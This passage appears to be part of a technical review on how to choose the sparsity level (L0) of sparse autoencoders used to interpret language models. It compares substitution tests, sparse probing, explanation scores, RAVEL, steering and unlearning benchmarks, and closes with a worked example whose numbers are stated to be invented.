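The substitution test can't check the last condition, because two different dictionaries can give the same output. If a poor choice of L0 leaves many equally good dictionaries, more data won't fix that.

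*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows that SAEs with almost the same sparsity and fidelity can differ greatly in how many of their most important latents reappear in another run. The researchers ranked each SAE's latents by how much removing each one raised cross-entropy. In TopK SAEs for GPT-2, 6.4% of the top 50 had a match in another run. Adding a small L1 penalty to the loss raised this to 94.9%, while L0 went from 64.0 to 63.5 and the error outside the dominant direction barely changed. The instability arose because several latents can combine in many ways to form that direction. Removing the instability did not require a different k or a better substitution score.

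### Comparing interventions at equal strength

Replacing a whole activation vector tests all the active latents together. Researchers can also change a chosen group of latents and check whether the output changes as expected. Comparisons between SAEs are then easy to get wrong, because intervening on one SAE's latents may change the model's activations more than intervening on the other's.

In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study this problem with pairs of sentences that need different verbs, such as "is" and "are". They measure how a group of latents differs between the two sentences, convert that difference into a change in activation, and add it to the activation vector for one of the sentences. They count a transfer if the model then prefers the other sentence's verb.

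Zhang and colleagues keep the dictionary fixed and compare two sets of latent values for the same activations, one from the SAE's encoder and one from a least-squares fit. Because the fit gives changes of a different size and direction from the encoder's, the researchers rescale the changes to equal strength by matching either their total length or the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the change.

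On 304 new inputs for Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap between the two effects, measured in the model's raw scores for the two verbs, was 0.181 with matching by length and 0.021 with matching by KL divergence. Matching by length lost 11 of the 175 transfers that the encoder's values produced, while matching by KL divergence lost none. On a small set of sentences about gender, matching the length separately at each token worked better than either method.

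The same control would matter when comparing sparsity levels. An SAE with 50 active latents may give a concept's latent a higher value than an SAE with 200, so a stronger effect on the output wouldn't show that the sparser SAE's latent is more accurate. Zhang and colleagues didn't vary L0, so it is unknown how much the control would change such a comparison.

Their method diagnoses differences and isn't a test that an SAE can pass. It sets the strength using the output on each test sentence, and the KL divergence includes the two verbs, so some of the agreement is built in. When they left the verbs out, matching still narrowed the gaps for subject–verb agreement compared with no rescaling, but the equivalent change widened the gaps for gender. They also warn that agreement with the encoder's values doesn't make an intervention faithful to the model.

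### What the average hides

Nearly all the figures in this section are averages over tokens, and a rare failure hardly affects an average. Suppose the tokens that determine whether a model refuses dangerous requests make up one in 10,000 of the test tokens. If an SAE raises the loss on those tokens by 5, which is enough to destroy the behaviour, the average loss rises by 0.0005, too little to notice next to a total rise of 0.1. Rajamanoharan and colleagues evaluate each SAE on about 2 million tokens, so a behaviour that occurs once in a million tokens would appear about twice.

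A low L0 makes an SAE more likely to leave out a rare feature, even where it matters to the model's output. When few latents can be active, training lowers the loss most by using them for common features.

A small group of tokens can also distort an average in the other direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the dominant direction accounts for 97% of the variance when the first token of each text is included and 3% when it isn't. Explained variance for that model can therefore depend mostly on one token per text, and scores from studies that treat the first token differently aren't comparable.

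Small average differences can also change individual decisions. An average gap of only 0.18 was enough to lose 11 transfers under length matching, because the model sometimes scored the two verbs almost equally.

A better test for a particular behaviour is to run the substitution only on text where the model shows that behaviour, and count how often it still does. For refusals, a trainer could repeat this at several values of L0 and find the sparsest SAE with which the model refuses as often as it does without the substitution. That SAE's L0 would be the minimum for preserving refusals, but the test would not set a maximum, because denser SAEs would normally pass too.

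## Which tests of individual latents should decide the choice?

The substitution test sets no upper limit on L0, so the limit has to come from tests of individual latents, which measure whether a latent responds to a single concept or controls one. Of the tests in common use, sparse probing on many labelled tasks is the best guide to L0. Sparse probing doesn't show whether the model uses the concept, so trainers should combine it with a test that changes the model's output. Scores for how well words can describe a latent are a poor guide, because they usually favour the sparsest SAE.

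### What each test rewards

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) combines eight tests and reports results for more than 200 SAEs, with L0s from 20 to 1,000. One test, loss recovered, is a form of the substitution test, and the other seven concern the latents.

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to recognize a labelled concept, such as the language of a text or the profession in a biography. The tester finds the latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a simple classifier on those latents alone. A classifier restricted to one latent does well only if the SAE has a latent close to the concept. The original suite has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) assembled 113 datasets, and the suite now includes a version of the test based on them.

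Feature absorption occurs when one concept implies another. An SAE with latents for "pig" and "mammal" should activate both on the word "pig", but it can use one fewer active latent if "mammal" fires on every mammal except pigs. The test measures this effect on latents that detect a word's first letter. A latent for words starting with S might fire on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%, where more specific latents carry the first-letter information. The absorption score is the share of this information that the more specific latents carry.

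In two tests, the tester removes a concept and checks what else changes. For spurious correlation removal, the tester trains a classifier on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, so that it learns gender as well as profession. The tester then sets the latents most related to gender to zero and measures how well the classifier recognizes professions in a balanced set. If its accuracy rises from 60% to 72%, and a classifier trained directly on professions reaches 90%, the score is 12/30, or 0.4. Targeted probe perturbation uses a separate classifier for each of several classes. The tester removes the latents that matter most to one class, and the score is higher if that class's classifier gets worse while the others don't.

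RAVEL tests disentanglement by editing latents and checking the language model's answers. A training procedure selects which latents to edit. The tester copies their values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still giving its language as French. The score averages two results, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving the others unchanged.

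The unlearning test sets latents that respond to dangerous biology to negative values whenever they fire. A sparse autoencoder scores well if this lowers the model's accuracy on questions about that subject but hardly changes its accuracy on unrelated questions.

In automatic explanation, a language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a short description. It then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the latent, and the score is the accuracy of these predictions.

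Steering tests add a latent's decoder direction to the activations while the model generates text. In the AxBench benchmark, a language model gives the text three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* explains that the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so text that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction scores zero.

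### How the scores change with L0

No single L0 is best on all these tests. Karvonen and colleagues found that explanations were often better at low L0, while reconstruction, RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation improved as L0 rose, with the last two scoring best at L0s above 400. Scores on sparse probing and spurious correlation removal were sometimes best at intermediate L0s. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, but this range depends on how much weight each test gets, and they warn against combining the scores into one number.

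Absorption usually falls as L0 rises. In the SoftSAE results described earlier, it fell about tenfold between the lowest and highest L0. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* describes the opposite trend in its own SAEs, but its plots show one minus the absorption score, which reverses every curve and may have caused a misreading. The usual trend also makes more sense, because when an SAE has plenty of active latents, leaving one out has little benefit.

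*Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) gives the clearest numbers for explanation and probing. It compares standard BatchTopK SAEs with SAEs that select latents mainly by the angle between the activation vector and the latent's direction. A standard encoder also gives higher scores to longer activation vectors, even though the next layer of most current models discards the length. The SAEs have 65,536 latents and were trained on activations from a middle layer of Qwen3-8B, using 50 million tokens.

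| k | Probing accuracy, standard | Probing accuracy, angle-based | Latents explained, standard | Latents explained, angle-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.653 | 0.733 | 53.0% | 49.5% |
| 20 | 0.695 | 0.782 | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| 40 | 0.678 | 0.792 | 35.0% | 32.5% |
| 80 | 0.731 | 0.816 | 35.0% | 30.0% |
| 160 | 0.693 | 0.788 | 18.0% | 21.5% |

Each probe here uses a single latent. A latent counts as explained if its description predicts at least half of the held-out cases correctly. The share of latents explained fell as k grew in both designs. Each percentage comes from 200 latents, so a figure of 35% has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The fall from 53% to 18% is far larger than that, but the difference between 35% and 30% could be chance.

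Probing accuracy peaks at a k of 80 in both designs, and the angle-based design scores 8 to 11 points higher than the standard SAE at every k tested. Varying k changes the standard SAE's accuracy by about 8 points, so switching encoders would improve accuracy at least as much as tuning k.

The peak is weak evidence, because scores vary much more between SAEs with the same stated settings than between values of k. With k at 80 and the same stated model, layer, width and training length, SAEs score 0.731 and 0.816 in one part of the paper but 0.530 and 0.648 in another.

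The best L0 for probing was higher in other sweeps. It was about 200 in those by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso described earlier. Among the widest SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained, ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 did best when the classifier could use only one latent. On Gemma 2 9B, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a higher L0 gave better classifiers at a given width, so they used the least sparse SAE available at each width. But their classifiers used 16 or 128 latents, so they could combine several latents to detect a concept that the SAE had split. A trainer who cares whether single latents match concepts should therefore choose L0 by classifiers that use one latent, or at most a few.

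### Why good explanations are weak evidence

Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 (cited in Gerasimov and colleagues) that latents in SAEs trained on randomly initialized language models can also receive plausible explanations. Such a model has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words it receives. So a latent that fires on the word "dog" is easy to describe even if the model does nothing with the word.

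Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar control, training one set of TopK SAEs on Pythia-1B and another on the same network before any training. Explanation scores were only slightly higher for the trained model, but sparse probing separated the two much better. In the probing test, SAEs from the untrained network did about as well as, or worse than, individual coordinates of the activation vector. Part of that difference comes from the models rather than the SAEs, since classifiers given the whole activation vector reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the untrained one.

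Choosing L0 by explanation score could therefore favor latents that describe the input text, whether or not they describe anything the model has learned. A trainer who wants to use explanations could also train an SAE at each L0 on a copy of the model with random weights, and subtract its score from that of the SAE trained on the real model. The L0 with the largest difference would be a better choice than the one with the highest score, but this doubles the number of SAEs to train.

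The way the test samples passages also affects the score. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, the language model sees 14 short passages, four containing the latent's activations and ten chosen at random. For a latent that rarely fires, answering "no" every time would be right on ten of the 14, or 71%. A score of 0.84 is less impressive against that baseline than against 50%.

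The baseline also changes with L0. With 16,384 latents and an L0 of 50, a latent with the average firing rate would fire at least once in about 6% of random 21-token passages, if its activations were spread evenly. At an L0 of 320, it would fire in about 34% of them. The description must then account for many ordinary activations as well as the strongest ones, so part of the fall in explanation scores at high L0 may come from a harder test rather than from worse latents.

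Explanation scores contain some information about the latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that reappear in nearly every training run had 4.5 times as many perfect scores as those that almost never reappear. But SAEs with similar scores can still differ greatly. In longer runs by Naihin and Stambler, with k at 80, the standard and angle-based SAEs explained the same share of variance, and about 20% of the latents in each had good descriptions. Yet single-latent probing accuracy was 0.667 for the standard SAE and 0.813 for the angle-based one, and removing a concept's latents did much less damage to other concepts in the angle-based SAE.

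### Checking the tests against known features

Synthetic data can show whether a test prefers the right latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) trained 35 SAEs on the large synthetic benchmark described earlier, whose true L0 is 34. The SAEs covered five designs at each of seven L0s from 15 to 45. Chanin ranked them with synthetic versions of three tests, then compared each ranking with one based on how closely the SAEs' decoder directions matched the true features. The rank correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

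| Test | Latents used or removed | Rank correlation with the match to true directions |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 16 | 0.87 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 | −0.03 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 10 | 0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 500 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did well. Targeted probe perturbation scores were unrelated to the quality of the directions when the test removed ten latents. Spurious correlation removal was reasonable with ten latents, but with 500 it tended to give higher scores to worse SAEs. Even with ten, a perfect SAE, built from the true features, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

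Sparse probing tracked the accuracy of the latents' directions better than it tracked whether latents fired at the right times. A classifier can set its own threshold for each latent, so a latent that fires too often on weak evidence can still score nearly as well. In these experiments, the match to the true directions stayed high at high L0, while firing accuracy peaked and then fell in most designs. An L0 chosen by probing may therefore be too high for someone who needs to know which features are active on a particular token. The experiments can't show how large this error could become, because the highest L0 tested was only about a third above the true one.

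Chanin also measured noise by running each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, one of a widely used public set. From the spread, he calculated the smallest difference between two single scores that is unlikely to be chance:

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, five datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
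| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automatic explanation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The threshold for single-latent probing fell from 0.035 to 0.004 when the test used 113 datasets instead of five and a better-tuned classifier. In Naihin and Stambler's eight-task sweep, the standard SAE's best score was 0.036 above its next best. A test as noisy as the five-dataset version could barely distinguish the two values of k that produced those scores.

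These thresholds account for noise in the test but not for variation from training the SAE again. To measure that variation, Chanin trained four close variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three random starts each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably separated the variants. Four of the seven were measures of reconstruction, and the other three were RAVEL and the 113-dataset version of sparse probing, once with one latent and once with five. On many of the remaining scores, a different variant scored best in each of the three starts.

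Larger differences between SAEs are easier to detect. The 113-dataset probing test distinguished well between SAEs with a k of 50 and a k of 100, in two designs, throughout training. Scores on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation both got worse during training when the test removed 500 latents, so choosing by those scores would favor an SAE that had barely been trained.

### What a good anchor needs

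A test used to choose L0 should give its best score at a moderate L0, since otherwise optimising for it will only lead to one end of the range. It should agree with known features where these exist. It should measure a change in the model's behaviour, because a model can contain information that it never uses. Its noise should also be small compared with the differences in score between L0s.

| Test | L0 it favours | Agrees with known features | Changes the model's output | Noise |
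|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, many tasks | moderate | yes, for directions | no | low |
| Feature absorption | high | not tested | no | not measured |
| Spurious correlation removal | moderate | only with few latents | no | high |
| Targeted probe perturbation | above 400 | no | no | high |
| RAVEL | above 400 | not tested | yes | low |
| Unlearning | no clear trend | not tested | yes | not measured |
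| Automatic explanation | low | not tested | no | fairly low |
| Steering | unclear | not tested | yes | not measured |

Sparse probing meets three of the four criteria. The two removal tests switch latents off and measure the effect on a classifier that reads the activations. The language model produces no output in these tests, so they don't show whether the latents have a causal effect on what it outputs.

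RAVEL does change the model's output, and its noise is low, but higher scores for SAEs with L0s above 400 may not mean that their latents are better. The procedure that chooses which latents to copy can select any number of them, so a denser SAE gives it more to choose from. Karvonen and colleagues offer another explanation, that very sparse SAEs combine several concepts in each active latent. If so, RAVEL detects a real fault at low L0, but the score still doesn't show where L0 becomes too high. Like the substitution test, RAVEL is better for setting a minimum L0 than a maximum.

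Whether unlearning is a useful test depends heavily on the model and layer. Gemma 2 2B had enough knowledge for only one of the available unlearning tests. SAEs from the deepest layers tested scored close to zero at every width, so unlearning scores are of little use for choosing an L0 for those layers.

### The intended use changes the answer

Someone who wants to detect a concept should choose L0 by sparse probing on tasks similar to their own, and should also check whether they need an SAE at all. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers that used SAE latents with five standard kinds that used the activation vectors directly. For each of 113 datasets, they picked the best method on validation data, then scored it on separate test data. With plenty of labelled examples, SAE classifiers did best on validation data for only 14 datasets, and adding them to the options slightly lowered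 the average test score. SAE classifiers didn't help with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. When labels exist, the main reason to use an SAE is that a person can read its latents, which favours an L0 at which probes do well using very few latents.

For steering, the best evidence would come from a steering test, and explanation scores are a poor substitute, especially at high L0. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compared steering and explanation scores on three language models, at L0s from about 50 to 820. The SAE with better explanation scores also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if the scores were unrelated. The relationship was clear only at an L0 of about 50, where the figure was 77%. At an L0 of about 520, it was 39%, though with 15 SAEs this could be chance.

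The choice of latent greatly affects steering. The average steering score was between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2 on the three models. Choosing latents by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token raised it to between 0.29 and 0.40. The main results average over L0, so they don't identify the best L0 for steering. Wu and colleagues' AxBench paper found that prompting the model, or adding the difference between average activations with and without the concept, works better than SAE steering.

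Steering tests are also slow. Testing one SAE for Gemma 2 2B took about 15 hours on two graphics processors, while sparse probing took two minutes after a one-time setup. At those rates, testing ten L0s with three training runs each would take about 450 hours for steering and one hour for probing. A practical approach is to narrow the range by probing, then run the steering test on the two or three remaining candidates.

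A circuit is the chain of latents that leads to an output, and tracing one depends on the latents firing at the right times. If the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on some words that start with S, the circuit for those words will lack a step. This favours an L0 high enough to keep absorption low. But a 20-token sentence has 1,000 latent activations at an L0 of 50 and 8,000 at an L0 of 400, so a high L0 makes the circuit harder to read. Probing can't settle the trade-off because its results are largely unaffected by latents that fire too often. The trainer needs a substitution test on the behaviour under study, followed by interventions on the latents in the proposed circuit.

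### A level chosen on a benchmark scores too well on it

Suppose ten SAEs with different L0s are equally good, and each probing score has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.009. The highest score will be about 0.014 above the true value on average, because picking the highest favours lucky errors (selection bias). With five SAEs, the bias is about 0.010. It is smaller when one SAE is truly much better than the others, or when the SAEs share the same errors because they are scored on the same test examples.

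Testing on new examples from the same tasks removes only part of the bias, because the chosen L0 may also suit those particular tasks. In Naihin and Stambler's comparison on eight tasks, accuracy at recognizing languages was 0.644 with the standard SAE and 0.992 with the angle-based one. Dropping that task cut the angle-based SAE's average advantage from 14.9 to 12.0 points in that run. The standard SAE did better on the sentiment task. A benchmark with a different mix of tasks could therefore favour a different SAE.

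Some published scores are the best of several results. The unlearning test tries 16 combinations of settings on each SAE and reports the best result among those that leave the model's other knowledge almost intact. The steering study sets aside half of its instructions to choose the steering strength, which is sound, but it also keeps whichever group of latents steers best for each SAE. Part of the reported improvement may come from selecting the best group.

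Choosing L0 using test data can also strengthen a negative result. Kantamneni and colleagues chose the highest L0 after looking at average test scores. This should have helped the SAEs, but they still didn't beat the standard classifiers.

*Beyond the Hard Budget*, which adds sparsity penalties to TopK SAEs for vision models, has a better procedure for choosing λ. It picks the value that most improves a monosemanticity score on validation images, as long as reconstruction stays about as good as without the penalty. The score measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another. The paper then reports monosemanticity on test images, and separately reports class purity, the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common labelled class.

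For a supervised vision model with k at 32, the penalty on unselected latents raised average monosemanticity on ImageNet from 0.346 to 0.474 and class purity from 0.244 to 0.384, without worsening reconstruction. The agreement between the two scores is reassuring because purity depends on human labels, which the study did not use to choose λ. But purity isn't a fully independent check, because the labels for ImageNet's test images are not public and the study measured purity on the same validation images it used to choose λ.

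The same procedure would not work for choosing k. Both scores were highest at the smallest k tested, 32, for every model. For purity, this largely follows from arithmetic. With 8,192 latents and a k of 32, a latent with the average firing rate fires on 0.39% of images. Each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes makes up about 0.1% of images, so at most about a quarter of that latent's activations can come from one class. At a k of 128, the limit is about 6%. Purity is a fair way to compare values of λ at a fixed k, but it is biased against a higher k even if the latents are just as good.

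### A worked example

A trainer can use sparse probing to choose between L0s if they first set a minimum with the substitution test and then report the result on tasks that weren't used to make the choice. In an example with invented numbers, a trainer has SAEs from three training runs at each of six L0s. Before looking at any scores, the trainer splits the labelled tasks into two groups and names an L0 of 50 as a reference.

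| L0 | KL divergence in the substitution test | Probing accuracy on selection tasks | Standard error | Probing accuracy on untouched tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.24 | 0.741 | 0.005 | not measured |
| 50 (reference) | 0.15 | 0.766 | 0.005 | 0.757 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.784 | 0.005 | 0.771 |
| 200 | 0.06 | 0.788 | 0.005 | not measured |
| 400 | 0.04 | 0.779 | 0.005 | not measured |
| 800 | 0.03 | 0.752 | 0.005 | not measured |

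The trainer will accept a KL divergence of up to 0.10, which rules out L0s of 25 and 50. Of the rest, an L0 of 200 has the best probing accuracy, at 0.788 with a standard error of 0.005. Under the one-standard-error rule, the trainer chooses the sparsest SAE that scores at least 0.783, which is the one with an L0 of 100.

The trainer waits until then to run the untouched tasks on the chosen SAE and the reference. The chosen SAE's accuracy is 0.771, down from 0.784 on the selection tasks. Part of this drop could be due to selection bias, and part could be due to the untouched tasks being harder. Probing scores played no part in choosing the reference, yet its accuracy also fell, by 0.009, so harder tasks probably explain most of the chosen SAE's drop. The chosen SAE beats the reference by 0.014 on the untouched tasks, compared with 0.018 on the selection tasks, and 0.014 is the fairer figure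 to report. If the trainer now tried the other L0s on the untouched tasks and switched to the best, those tasks would become selection tasks too.

The standard error should reflect differences between training runs, since rerunning the test on one SAE misses most of the variation. Three runs give only a rough estimate. If the true standard error were 0.003, an L0 of 100 would no longer qualify and the rule would pick 200.

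The preference for the sparser SAE is also debatable. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, setting L0 too low did more harm than setting it too high, so a trainer who wants clean directions for steering has good reason to choose 200. Someone reading every active latent by hand may still prefer 100. The tolerance matters even more than the tie-break. If the trainer accepted a KL divergence of at most 0.05, both 100 and 200 would fail, and the same procedure would choose 400.
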